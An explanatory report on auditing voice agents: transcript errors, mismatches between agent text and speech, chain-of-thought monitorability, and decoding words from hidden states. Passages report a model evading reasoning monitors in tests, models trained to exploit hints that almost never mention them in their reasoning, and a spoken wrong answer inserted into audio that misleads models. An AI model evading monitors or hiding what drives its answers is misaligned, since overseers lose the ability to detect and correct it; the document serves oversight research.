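A transcript can be wrong even when the agent understood the caller correctly. OpenAI says the Realtime API's external transcript of the caller "may diverge somewhat from the model's interpretation". In one of OpenAI's examples, the transcript reads "I had otoo accident", but the agent correctly replies about an auto accident.

The difference can be larger. In *Gemini Live API*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reports telling an agent built on Gemini Live 2.5, "My wifi doesn't work." The transcript read "My wife isn't well", but the agent answered the question about wifi. A supervisor reading that transcript would think the agent had ignored what the user said about his wife. The report includes no recording that others could check. Later posts describe similar problems in newer versions, up to Gemini Live 3.8. Several users suspect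 that a separate speech recogniser produces the transcript, but Google has not confirmed this in the thread.

Developers in the thread disagree about what to do. One now runs a dedicated speech recogniser for the log and lets Gemini Live handle the conversation. Another objects that this brings back the cost and complexity that speech-to-speech models were supposed to remove. A third has the agent pass the caller's words to a tool. He reports that spoken Chinese sometimes appeared in the transcript as Japanese or Korean but reached the tool correctly. He also found that the text changed with the instructions, and asking the model to correct the words from context produced a more accurate but slightly different version. Text captured through a tool may therefore contain the model's edits as well as the caller's words.

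In *Inaccurate Transcript Despite Correct Realtime Understanding*, Royi describes a comparable problem with GPT-Realtime-2.1 in Hebrew. The agent's replies made sense, but parts of the transcript were gibberish. Staff at LiveKit, the platform Royi was using to build the voice agent, suggested adding a speech recogniser from another company, Deepgram. LiveKit's software can send each piece of audio to the model and the recogniser at the same time, so the recogniser adds no delay.

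The log still looked wrong after the change because LiveKit's dashboard kept showing text from the original recogniser. When Royi switched that recogniser off, correct Hebrew text arrived through a separate event stream, but the caller's side of the dashboard went blank. An auditor who receives a transcript should therefore ask which recogniser produced it, since a company may store a bad recogniser's output even after configuring a good one.

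In both cases, the users inferred what the model understood from its replies. A sensible reply is good evidence that the model understood a question about wifi, because few other questions would lead to the same answer. It is weaker evidence when the caller gives a date or an account number and the agent just says, "Thank you."

### Parloa's test of GPT-Live-1

Parloa, a company that sells voice agents to businesses, published a larger test on the day GPT-Live-1 opened to developers. Brückner (2026), in *What does it mean for a speech-to-speech model to understand a caller?*, compared GPT-Live-1's transcript of the caller with transcripts from two dedicated speech recognisers, Microsoft's Azure and Deepgram. All three systems received the same audio, which was made to sound like a phone call.

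The test used about 20,000 samples each in English and German. It used about 3,000 each in Spanish, French and Japanese, and Brückner treats those results as indicative only. Parloa measured word error rate for ordinary sentences. For numbers and codes that mix letters and digits, it counted an answer as correct only if every character was right. The table shows how GPT-Live-1 compared with the dedicated recognisers, in percentage points.

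| Type of speech | English | German | Spanish, French and Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | Within about 3 | Within about 3 | Within about 3.5 of the best recogniser |
| Numbers | Within about 1–2 | Within about 1–2 | Spanish similarly close; French and Japanese about 11–12 behind the best |
| Codes of letters and digits | Between the two recognisers | About 9–21 behind | About 11–18 behind the best |

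Codes are hard to transcribe partly because one wrong character makes the whole code wrong. If a system gets each character right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a six-character code right only about 89% of the time (0.98⁶). The model also has no surrounding sentence from which to guess a missing character.

Brückner reports differences between systems rather than their error rates, so the results don't show how often a German code goes wrong. Parloa also has a commercial interest in voice agents, and the test comes from the company alone. Still, the sample is large, and Parloa found no important change when it repeated the English and German tests on a newer version of the interface.

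When Parloa repeated parts of the test with the same audio and settings, overall accuracy barely changed, but about 20% of the items changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The dedicated recognisers were more consistent. Brückner does not give the accuracy for the repeated items, but if each of two runs were 80% accurate and 20% of items changed between them, half of the errors in one run would disappear in the other. An investigator who plays a disputed recording to the model again and gets the right transcript has therefore learned little about what happened during the call.

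Parloa's team first asked the agent to repeat what it had heard, a method called repeat-back. This gave much worse results than the transcript on some inputs, particularly codes. Repeat-back accuracy was up to 40 points lower in some tests with earlier, simpler instructions, so the score depended on the prompt as well as on how well the model recognized speech.

Brückner illustrates the problem with an imagined airline passenger whose booking code is AB7K42. The model captures the code correctly and the booking system can use it, but the agent reads it back as AB7K4. Someone who listened only to the recording would conclude that the agent had misheard. The passenger might also try to correct a code that was already right.

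To find out where such errors arise, Parloa looked at the text that GPT-Live-1 passed to other software when it delegated a task. In the English and German code tests, this text matched the transcript apart from capitalization and punctuation. Parloa therefore used the transcript to measure what the model had understood.

The match shows that the transcript contained the value that other systems would act on. It does not prove that the speaking model wrote the transcript, because text from a separate recogniser would also match if OpenAI's service used it to prepare the task. A company that runs its own backend can no longer repeat the comparison, because OpenAI supplied the task text only in early preview versions. If the company instead prepares a request from the transcript, the two will agree even if the voice model heard something else.

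Brückner also found that GPT-Live-1 handled numbers and codes more consistently across languages than GPT-Realtime did. However, Parloa scored the two models differently, using repeat-back for GPT-Realtime because it had no equivalent transcript for that model. Separate tests with tool calls gave similar results for GPT-Realtime, which makes the comparison more credible.

### Asking the model for a transcript

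In OpenAI's out-of-band transcription, the Realtime model transcribes the caller's words in a separate request. The result seems to be a record of how the model interpreted the speech, and it can be more accurate than an ordinary recogniser's transcript. In one of OpenAI's sample calls, the caller spells his name, Minhajul Hoque, and says it again later. The Realtime model, which has the earlier conversation as context, writes it correctly the second time, while the recogniser writes "Minhaj ul Haq". In another sample call, the recogniser writes the name in Arabic script.

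The method costs three to five times as much as the recogniser if the model receives only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much if it receives the whole conversation. OpenAI made this comparison in November 2025 with its recogniser gpt-4o-transcribe. It has since released another recogniser, and *GPT Live Transcribe* lists support for background context and keyword hints, so the method's advantage in accuracy may now be smaller.

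However, the transcript comes from a second run of the model, with instructions to act as a transcriber rather than as an insurance agent. It is not a record of the run that produced the reply, and OpenAI's logs show how far the two can differ. A caller gives a policy number, which the Realtime model transcribes out of band as X007-PX75 and the recogniser transcribes as AG007-PX75. According to the log, the agent reads the number back as "E G 0 0 7 - P X 7 5". When the caller objects and repeats the number, both transcripts have X007-PX75, but the agent thanks him, says it has the number now, and gives the same wrong one again.

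An auditor with only the out-of-band transcript would see the correct number twice and might conclude that the agent had understood. The reply shows that something went wrong, but not whether the agent misheard the number or misspoke it, as in Brückner's airline example. The number in a later command to the insurer's database would help determine which.

The second run can also invent text. At the start of another sample call, the caller says "Hello", and the out-of-band transcript reads "Hello. How can I help you today?" OpenAI's sample code may be partly responsible, because it sends the request as soon as the caller stops speaking, possibly before the service has added the audio to the conversation. The usage log lists no audio tokens for this request, but it does list them for later requests in the same call. This evidence is not conclusive, because the log for another call lists no audio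 even where the transcript is accurate. If the model did write the line without the caller's audio, it produced a greeting that fits the situation and looks like a transcript.

Access to the conversation has a similar disadvantage. Although it helped the model spell a name that had already come up, it could also lead the model to write the expected name when the caller says a different one. Out-of-band transcription is most useful as a check on the recogniser and the agent's reply. Where it conflicts with either, someone should listen to the recording.

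### When the agent's text and speech differ

For a text-guided model, the agent's text seems more reliable than a transcript of the caller, because the text shapes the speech. But the model can still skip, slur or add words when it generates the sound.

*TELEVAL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in 11 openly released models and OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio. The researchers transcribed each spoken reply with a speech recogniser, compared the transcript with the model's written reply, and subtracted the word error rate from 100%. For Chinese, they counted characters instead of words. The table shows six of the twelve results, along with an automatic estimate of speech quality (higher is better).

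| Model | Match between text and speech | Speech quality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.8% | 3.46 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 98.1% | 3.46 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 94.5% | 3.38 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 91.3% | 3.40 |
| SpeechGPT-2.0-preview | 83.3% | 2.45 |
| Mimo-Audio-Instruct | 31.6% | 1.80 |

Ten of the twelve models scored above 91%. As Li and colleagues point out, the recogniser's own errors account for part of the shortfall from 100%, and for the best models they might account for nearly all of it. An auditor could estimate this share by testing the recogniser on recordings whose wording is known.

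The two models with the worst match also had the worst speech quality, so the recogniser may have struggled with unclear audio. If so, a caller might have struggled with it too. Poor sound can't explain every difference, though, because Baichuan-Omni-1.5 had a lower match than GLM-4-Voice despite slightly better speech quality.

Assessing a speech model by its text alone can be misleading. Mimo-Audio-Instruct scored 99.4% for safe and moral answers, the highest of all twelve models, but Li and colleagues scored its written answers. Less than a third of that text matched the recogniser's transcript of the speech. A reviewer who approved the model from its text would therefore know very little about what callers would hear.

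Users of commercial systems report similar problems. In *Realtime Transcription Mismatch and gpt 4o transcribe latest*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer says that some phrases appear only in the transcript and others only in the audio. Another writes that the Realtime model's speech often differs wildly from the accompanying text. No one in the thread provides recordings or counts, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

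A company can run Li and colleagues' comparison on its own calls by transcribing the agent's recorded speech and checking it against the text in the log. It should check both the audio received from the provider and the audio played to the caller. If a word is missing from both, the model or the provider's service dropped it. If it is missing only from the played audio, the company's software or the phone connection lost it. For prices, doses and appointment times, where one wrong word matters, someone may also need to listen to the speech or have another model judge the audio directly.

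### What a correct transcript leaves out

Even an accurate transcript leaves out how the words sounded. Li and colleagues' test sentences include "You really thought of everything", spoken once happily and once angrily. Thanking the speaker for the compliment suits the happy version but would annoy an angry speaker. In another pair, a child and an adult each say they have forgotten their keys and can't get into the house. Suggesting a locksmith is reasonable for the adult, but the child should probably call a parent. In cases like these, an auditor who sees only the text can't tell whether the agent's reply was appropriate, or whether the voice affected it.

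The recogniser often has this information but leaves it out of the transcript. Glazer and colleagues used probes on Whisper's encoder to identify three things that its normal output omits: the speaker's gender (94.6% accuracy), which of four English accents the speaker had (97.0%), and whether the recording was clean or noisy (90.0%).

Hesitation is easier to write down, but recognisers tend to leave it out. In one of OpenAI's sample calls, the recogniser dropped "Yeah" from the start of one request and "this is important" from the end of the next. For out-of-band transcription, OpenAI instructs the model to keep every "um", stutter and false start, but not to add labels such as "[cough]" or "[sigh]" on its own initiative. A transcript that follows these instructions can still omit a patient's coughing.

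Overlapping speech causes a different problem, because a printed transcript usually puts one speaker after the other. With GPT-Live-1, the captions for both speakers can change at once, and their timing is only approximate. OpenAI's migration guide notes that a caller's "yes" may confirm an appointment, acknowledge a question or refer to an earlier suggestion. If the patient says "yes" while the agent is still listing appointment times, only a recording with both voices aligned can show which time she had just heard.

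Some important sounds aren't speech. When an agent phones a patient and reaches an answering machine, it has to wait for the beep before leaving its message. The guide gives this as an example of a decision that requires the original sound. If the agent starts too early, the transcript will contain its whole message, even though the machine recorded only the end.

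## Does the agent reason in text that someone can read?

The text a voice agent produces can be a script or a record of how it worked out its answer. If the clinic's agent writes "I can offer you Thursday at two" and then says those words, the text is a script. A record of its reasoning would be more like "She needs an interpreter, and the interpreter only works on Thursday afternoons, so two o'clock is the only option." The patient doesn't hear this, but it could help an investigator see why the agent offered only one slot.

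Moshi's text stream and GLM-4-Voice's text blocks contain only the words the agent is to speak, so an operator could save all of that text and still have no explanation for what the agent said.

Researchers sometimes call a script a "chain of thought" too. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Streaming Full-Duplex End-to-End Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Arora, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes SCoT, a model that works in two-second blocks. In each block, SCoT transcribes what the user said, writes the words of its reply and then generates the speech. A log of this text would be a native transcript of both speakers but contain no reasoning.

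The researchers tested which parts of this text improve the spoken replies. They measured the replies by perplexity, where lower is better. A version without text scored 313.8. Writing the reply before speaking it lowered the score to 42.3, while transcribing only the user raised it to 432.7. The version that did both scored 55.2 and took longer to respond than the one that wrote only its reply. A developer who chose the best-scoring version would have no transcript of what the user said.

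### Why reasoning text is useful to a monitor

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued for monitoring reasoning text in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Today's language models reason in ordinary language, so a person or another model can read the reasoning and look for signs of intent to misbehave.

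The argument is strongest for difficult tasks. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), earlier research found that models need written steps to solve hard enough problems, which forces them to reveal their reasoning. On an easy task, a model can reach its answer without writing the steps, so the text may leave out reasoning that affected the answer. Much of a phone agent's work, such as moving an appointment, is easy in this sense.

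The same paper proposes scoring reasoning text for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer). It also warns that developers could lose readable reasoning by changing how they reward models in training or by adopting designs that reason in hidden states instead of words.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. This directly affects voice agents because Astra is one of the models GPT-Live-1 can delegate to.

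OpenAI also found that Astra could evade monitors that read its reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed it to do so. The company saw no evidence that Astra hid its reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions, but a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning is more likely to miss bad behaviour when it occurs.

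Astra also uses a looped architecture, which passes hidden states through the same layers repeatedly so the model can do more computation before writing each token. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed, mainly because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. A voice model that answers without writing out its reasoning already has this problem, whatever its architecture.

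### Reasoning while the caller listens

If a voice model finishes its reasoning before it speaks, the caller has to wait. STITCH, which Chiang and colleagues built from GLM-4-Voice, avoids most of this delay by reasoning while its earlier speech is playing.

GLM-4-Voice generates each block of text and speech in less time than the speech takes to play, which leaves time to generate up to 121 reasoning tokens per block. STITCH uses 100. One version, STITCH-R, generates a block of reasoning before each block of speech. Another, STITCH-S, speaks first and then starts to reason, so it responds as quickly as a model without reasoning.

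Across five sets of maths questions, STITCH-S answered 78.0% correctly, compared with 63.0% for a version trained without reasoning and 79.1% for a version that finished its reasoning before speaking. Reasoning in pieces lowered accuracy more on GSM8K, the hardest set, where STITCH-S scored 56.7% and the version that reasoned first scored 64.9%.

Special tokens mark the start and end of each block of reasoning, so an operator could easily save the reasoning separately from the script. The blocks also give a live monitor some warning. On GSM8K, STITCH-R's reasoning averaged 322 tokens, so it was usually complete by the fourth block, when the model still had almost half of its script to write. With STITCH-S, the first two seconds of speech come before any reasoning, but that speech usually just restates the question.

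Chiang and colleagues also replaced STITCH-R's reasoning with text from other models. Reasoning from stronger models generally made the answers more accurate, and reasoning from a weak model made them less accurate. The spoken answer therefore depends at least partly on the reasoning text. However, in about 5% of 1,310 GSM8K answers, the script contained a calculation that was not in the preceding reasoning. An investigator would need both texts to follow how the model reached those answers.

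### Turning reasoning into speech

Written reasoning is often too long to read aloud, and may contain equations. *Think, Verbalize, then Speak* (Woo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds a small model called ReVerT to a cascade to rewrite the reasoning for speech. The main language model reasons in text, which ReVerT processes as it is generated. After each segment, ReVerT either continues to the next or writes a short, speakable summary of the reasoning since its last summary. A speech synthesiser reads each summary aloud while the main model continues reasoning.

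With Qwen2.5-7B as the reasoning model, the system answered 92.65% of GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 92.72% for the model's original written answers. The spoken answers averaged 44 words instead of 154. ReVerT typically began its first summary after 2.7 seconds, whereas a version that waited for the complete reasoning took 8.1 seconds.

This design could leave a useful log, because each spoken summary follows the reasoning it is based on. If the clinic's agent said "there's no fee", an investigator could go straight to the reasoning behind it.

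The summaries still need checking, because ReVerT probably turned some correct solutions into wrong or incomplete spoken answers. On college-level science questions, the reasoning model answered 50.7% correctly on its own, but the score fell to 47.3% with the standard version of ReVerT and to 42.1% with a much smaller version. The reasoning model was the same each time, so these results cast doubt on Woo and colleagues' argument that any factual errors come from that model because ReVerT only rephrases. An auditor who read only the reasoning would miss errors that ReVerT introduced.

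### Speaking progress updates

Some systems give the caller short progress updates while they reason. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (Ao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the main model reasons in text and a much smaller model writes one-sentence updates.

The main model requests the first update as soon as the user finishes speaking, before it has done any reasoning. It requests more when it reaches a preliminary conclusion. If an update finishes playing while the model is still reasoning, the system can trigger another. When the model finishes reasoning, the system cancels any updates it has not started to voice. It then adds the updates the user heard to the main model's context, so that the final answer is consistent with them.

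On spoken maths questions, the system scored 87.6%, compared with 88.5% for a model that reasoned in silence before speaking and 74.5% for one that did not reason. Silence during reasoning fell from 12.8 to 0.4 seconds. However, the final answer came an average of 4.3 seconds after the reasoning was complete, because the system finishes any update it has started.

An operator could log the reasoning, the updates and the cancellations. A recording of the call would be a poor substitute, because the updates omit most of the reasoning and the system's speed affects which updates the caller hears. On faster hardware, the reasoning may finish before the system has voiced an update that a slower machine would have played. Even the log wouldn't show exactly what information produced an update, because the small model works from the main model's hidden states instead of its written reasoning.

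The updates could help callers catch mistakes. Ao and colleagues constructed an example in which a question describes the shore as "64 seconds away". The model treats this as an error for 64 feet and mentions the change in an update, and the user interrupts to correct the model. The researchers did not implement or test such interruptions, and a caller could correct only the mistakes that the system mentioned.

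### GPT-Live's delegation to a text model

OpenAI says GPT-Live's voice model decides many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or call a tool. When it delegates a question to a text model, it can keep talking while it waits. In ChatGPT, the text model was GPT-5.5 at launch. Developers who use GPT-Live-1 in their own products can choose Astra, another OpenAI model or another company's model for the text model.

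InfoQ's *OpenAI Details GPT-Live’s Architecture for Continuous Stateful Voice Interaction* (2026) describes an asynchronous connection between the audio system and the software that handles delegation, tools and storage. The voice model can therefore speak about a request before the text model has finished reasoning about it.

Suppose a patient asks the clinic, "Can you move my Tuesday appointment to Thursday, and is there a fee?" The clinic normally charges for late changes but waives the fee if it cancelled the patient's previous appointment. The table shows what each decision could leave in the clinic's records.

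| Decision | Model responsible | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she has finished speaking when she pauses after "Thursday" | Voice model | Audio and approximate timings, but no written reason |
| Whether to delegate the question about the fee | Voice model | A delegation notice if it does; no notice if it answers by itself |
| Which slot is free and whether the fee applies | Text model | Tool calls, the answer it returns and, if the model exposes it, reasoning text |
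| What to say while waiting | Voice model | Audio and transcript |
| How to phrase the result | Voice model | The text model's answer, for comparison with the transcript and audio |

If the text model returns "no fee this time, because we cancelled your last visit", the voice model might say, "There's no fee for changes." The clinic could find the error by comparing the two, but no text would explain why the voice model left out the condition.

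Answers the voice model gives without delegating to the text model are harder to investigate. If the voice model interrupts the patient after "Thursday" and she never asks about the fee, the text model receives no fee question to reason about. If the voice model answers the fee question itself, the transcript contains the answer but no reasoning behind it. A clinic could search for calls in which the agent discussed fees without delegating.

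The clinic can read the text model's reasoning if it chooses a model that exposes it, as some openly released models do. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Live-1 for developers shows how an application passes the text model's final answer back to the voice model, but does not mention the reasoning behind that answer.

OpenAI says that delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it, and that its published safety evaluations tested GPT-Live-1 with delegation. The results therefore apply to the combination of models that OpenAI tested. A clinic that connects GPT-Live-1 to another company's model needs to test that combination itself.

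### Does the reasoning match the sound?

Even when an operator can read a model's reasoning, it may have little to do with the audio the model received. Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied two openly released models, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering questions about recordings, such as which animal was making a sound or what emotion a speaker was expressing.

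To test whether the answers depended on the reasoning, the researchers edited the text and had the models answer again. They cut off the end, inserted mistakes, replaced words with meaningless filler, or paraphrased all of it. Paraphrasing rarely changed the answers, but the other edits did, and their effect grew as the researchers removed or corrupted more of the text. The models therefore seem to have used the content of their reasoning instead of writing it to justify an answer they had already chosen.

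The researchers then degraded the audio. Both models' performance dropped sharply only when the added noise was louder than the original sound, or when silence replaced more than 60% of the recording.

In the most extreme test, the researchers replaced the whole recording with silence. Another language model then rated how closely the new reasoning matched the reasoning for the original recording, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (the same meaning). A model whose reasoning reflected the silence should have scored low.

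| Questions | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Animal sounds | 3.01 | 2.35 |
| Language spoken | 2.63 | 2.40 |
| Speaker's gender | 2.87 | 2.95 |
| Speaker's emotion | 3.10 | 2.64 |
| MMAR (mixed real-world sounds) | 3.19 | 2.81 |
| MMAU (expert-level audio questions) | 3.65 | 3.39 |

Mousavi and colleagues report that Audio Flamingo 3 often described sounds that weren't there, while Qwen2.5-Omni frequently wrote that it could hear nothing. They illustrate this by comparing Audio Flamingo 3's score of 3.65 on MMAU with Qwen2.5-Omni's 2.35 on animal sounds, but the gap is much smaller on the same questions. The scores also don't directly measure whether a model invents sounds, because the models still had the written question, and that could have led to similar reasoning with and without sound.

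Adding speech to a recording had a clearer effect. When the researchers inserted a synthetic voice that repeated a wrong answer, no louder than the original sound, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on the animal questions fell from about 75% to about 25%. Qwen2.5-Omni was somewhat more robust, but its accuracy also dropped considerably.

The study tested written answers, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens in spoken conversations. The result still shows why a monitor needs the audio as well as the reasoning. If the clinic's agent writes "the patient sounds certain about Thursday", someone has to listen to the recording to check whether she did.

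### Can incomplete reasoning still help?

Text models' written reasoning also leaves out some things that influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly released reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, adding hints such as a suggestion that the user preferred a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model.

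A monitor that reads such reasoning will miss some influences but can still catch many. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning text can be useful for monitoring without exactly reflecting a model's computation, as long as it contains enough information about the behaviour the monitor is trying to detect. A clinic may learn from the reasoning whether its agent is inventing fees, even if the text doesn't mention everything that affected the agent's choice of words.

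Young's results also suggest that the final answer is a poor substitute for the reasoning. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and about 28.6% of the final answers. The exact figures depend on the method, since different ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that varied by 12.9 percentage points. But the gap is large, and it matters for voice agents because companies often keep only a transcript of the answer.

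The usefulness of reasoning text also depends on training. Young describes earlier work in which Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a higher reward. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned them in their reasoning less than 2% of the time, so a monitor looking for this behaviour in the reasoning would have missed almost all of it.

For a voice agent, reasoning text is therefore most useful as a source of warnings. If the reasoning contains a plan to mislead the patient, the operator should investigate. If it contains nothing suspicious, the operator still needs to check the recording and the tool calls.

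### When there is no reasoning text

MOSS-Speech writes no script or reasoning when it answers aloud, so an investigator has only the recording, the speech tokens, the hidden states and any commands the agent sent to other systems. A written explanation requested afterwards would come from a separate run of the model.

Operators can get a little more evidence by changing the agent's tools. For example, the clinic's booking system could require the agent to enter a written reason, such as "patient request" or "interpreter availability", when it makes each change. The reason might be incomplete or wrong, like any other reasoning text, but the clinic could check it against the calendar and the recording.

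A model might also reason in speech tokens that it never plays aloud. STITCH, ReVerT and the think-aloud system all reason in text, so their results don't show whether this would work. It would probably be slower than reasoning in text. STITCH-R uses about 322 text tokens of reasoning for an average GSM8K question, which take about 4 seconds to generate at 80 tokens a second. At three to four text tokens per second of speech, the same reasoning would last 80 to 107 seconds if spoken. A model that uses 12.5 speech tokens per second of audio would need roughly 1,000 to 1,350 tokens, which would take 13 to 17 seconds to generate at the same rate. Developers who want fast answers therefore have a reason to keep the reasoning in text.

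If a model did reason in this way, an operator who saved the tokens could turn them into sound and transcribe them, but only if they still formed recognisable speech. Unless training required recognisable speech, the model could come to use the tokens in ways that helped it reach the right answer but sounded meaningless to a listener.

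## Can the words be read from the model's internal states?

A speech model that emits no text may still represent words as text internally before it answers. In June 2026, researchers reported this in some models that process and generate speech tokens. While such a model processes a spoken word, the matching text token can often be decoded from its middle layers, although nobody trained the model to transcribe speech. The researchers call this implicit latent transcription.

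An investigator can find out which words the patient and the agent spoke from the recording or the speech tokens. Hidden states might provide information that the sound can't, such as whether the agent took the patient to mean Tuesday or Thursday, or what it was preparing to say when she interrupted.

The experiments used SIMS, a family of models whose vocabulary includes both text and speech tokens. The main model started as the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, a text model. About a third of its further training data was interleaved speech and text, the kind of data that MOSS-Speech's developers also used. Each word appears as either speech or text, so the model never receives a spoken word with its transcript. SIMS models continue recordings rather than hold conversations, so they are simpler than the clinic's agent.

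### Three ways to decode a hidden state

A language model normally chooses a token only after its last layer. An output stage compares the final hidden state with a stored list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the closer the match, the more probable the token. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies the same output stage to hidden states from earlier layers:

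p(w) = exp(u(w) · h) / Σ exp(u(v) · h)

Here h is the hidden state (usually rescaled first), and u(w) is the output stage's list of numbers for the token w. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The sum below the line covers every token v in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. The method needs no training, but it assumes that a middle layer represents words the same way the last layer does. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how language models choose between writing systems, warns that the results can be unreliable in early layers, because the model was never trained to pass those hidden states directly to the output stage.

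The researchers also compared the hidden states with those the model produces for written words. For each word in a large collection, they averaged the hidden states from n different written contexts, t₁ to tₙ:

r(w) = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / n

The latent lens ranks the words in a collection by how close each word's average r(w) is to the hidden state h of the speech. It doesn't depend on the output stage, but it can find only words in the collection.

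Their third decoder was a linear probe, the kind of simple classifier that Glazer and colleagues used to detect errors in Whisper. It has almost the same formula as the logit lens:

p(w) = exp(a(w) · h + b(w)) / Σ exp(a(v) · h + b(v))

The researchers learned the numbers a(w) and b(w) from speech whose words they already knew, and left the speech model unchanged. They trained a separate probe for each model, layer and type of word they wanted to predict. A probe can find words in whatever form a layer represents them, as long as a weighted sum can separate one word from another. It may also find patterns that the speech model never uses.

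### "London" before the model speaks

To see what the model represents while it listens, the researchers gave it short spoken sentences without their last word, such as "The capital of the United Kingdom is". As the model hears "Kingdom", the logit lens first decodes "king" and then the full word. "London" also becomes decodable in the middle layers before the model generates any of its sound.

The decoders recover few of the spoken words from the early layers. Text is much easier to decode from the middle layers, where the hidden states contain the current word and some likely continuations. It becomes much harder to decode close to the output, as the model shifts to predicting the next speech token. A similar pattern led MOSS-Speech's developers to separate speech and text in the last four layers.

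Words also form gradually as more sound arrives. The logit lens shows "why" before "white", and "tea" and then "teach" before "teacher". For "Pakistan", it shows "pack", then "istan", then the whole name. If a patient asked about her diet, a live monitor that looks for alarming words might therefore detect "die" before the word was complete.

"London" is one of the clearer cases. The researchers used 282 such prompts, including "The day that comes after Sunday is" and "a baby dog is called a". With the logit lens, the missing answer was the top candidate at some point for 23.2% of the prompts and among the top 30 for 56.8%. A monitor meant to stop the clinic's agent from offering the wrong day would therefore often have no clear warning.

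### How often the decoders found the word

The main measure was cumulative Recall@10. The transcript showed which word was spoken and which speech tokens it covered. A word counted as recovered if its text token was among the decoder's ten most likely candidates at any of those positions, in any layer.

The table shows the results for the main Llama model. The controlled prompts were synthetic recordings of the short sentences described above. The natural speech came from 2,100 recordings, 300 from each of seven public collections.

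| Decoder | Current word, controlled prompts | Current word, natural speech |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61.9% | 71.7% |
| Latent lens | 68.1% | 40.3% |
| Linear probes | 87.7% | 89.4% |

All three decoders found many of the words, so the result is unlikely to be due to one method. Natural speech improved the logit lens's score but greatly reduced the latent lens's, so tests on clean synthetic prompts are a poor guide to a decoder's performance on real calls. The latent lens's score also varied with the type of speech. It recovered 76.3% of words in VCTK, a collection of short read sentences, but only 24.5% in the Spoken Wikipedia Corpus. The probes were more consistent, ranging from 82.1% to 97.4%.

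The next word was harder to recover. On controlled prompts, the latent lens had it among its ten candidates 41.2% of the time and the probes 30.6%. On natural speech, the latent lens had it 20.0% of the time and the probes 57.4%. The logit lens, on controlled prompts, ranked the next word first in 10.3% of cases, in the top five in 19.2% and in the top 30 in 45.8%.

To check that the decoders weren't just listing common words, the researchers also searched for different words that were about as common as the spoken one. On natural speech, the latent lens listed such a word among its ten candidates 6.3% of the time and the probes 8.2%. The decoders therefore detect something about the particular word spoken.

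The right word is often readable only briefly. A spoken word typically covered six speech tokens, but in 82.2% of the cases where the logit lens found the right word in a layer, it did so at no more than two positions. Only 37.7% of the recovered words stayed among the ten candidates for at least five consecutive layers. Checking only the last speech token of each word reduced recall from about 62% to 33.9%, and checking only the first reduced it to 9.2%.

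### Searching without knowing the answer

These recall figures use a much looser standard than transcript accuracy. Suppose the patient says "Thursday", and the decoder's ten candidates at one position include "Thursday", "Tuesday", "third" and "thirty". Recall@10 counts this as a success because the researchers know which word to look for. Someone without the transcript couldn't tell which of the ten words she said.

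The full search makes the problem much worse. The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 has 28 layers, so a word that covers six speech tokens produces 6 × 28 lists of 10 candidates, or 1,680 entries. Many are repeats, but the right word only has to appear once to count.

A monitor could instead search for particular words. Suppose the clinic wants to find every mention of a fee, and the word "fee" occurs three times in a call of 1,500 words. At its rates for natural speech, the latent lens would detect about 1.2 of the three mentions (3 × 0.403). It would also raise about 94 false alarms on the other words (1,497 × 0.063), so roughly one alarm in 80 would be correct. The probes would detect about 2.7 mentions and raise about 123 false alarms.

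This calculation is rough because the false-alarm rates come from words about as common as the ones in the recordings. A rarer word such as "fee" would probably appear among the candidates less often. To reduce false alarms, the clinic could require the word to be the top candidate or to persist for several layers, but it would then miss more real mentions. With the logit lens, the current word was the top candidate at some position and layer only 37.2% of the time.

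A fairer test would decode one word at each position and compare the result with what was said. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) ran a similar test on Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, two models that take in speech and answer in text. It applied the logit lens to 1,000 recordings, took only the top candidate at each position, and calculated the share of these tokens that appeared anywhere in the correct transcript. The best layer scored 34% for Ultravox and 23% for Qwen2-Audio, even though the measure ignores word order.

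Some of the output was fluent but wrong. For a recording that contained "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", Ultravox's hidden states produced "the House of Commons in July". The date is wrong, but an investigator might still find the phrase more convincing than a string of fragments. Qwen2-Audio's output was more fragmented and mixed several languages.

Billa tested whether such text is still useful by giving the text from Ultravox's last layer to a separate copy of Llama 3.1, the text model inside Ultravox, and asking it the same questions. The table compares the two models on four tasks.

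| Task | Ultravox, from the audio | Llama 3.1, from the decoded text |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news item (4 options) | 86.7% | 88.1% |
| Positive or negative opinion (2 options) | 84.2% | 51.3% |
| Commonsense question (5 options) | 66.9% | 33.1% |
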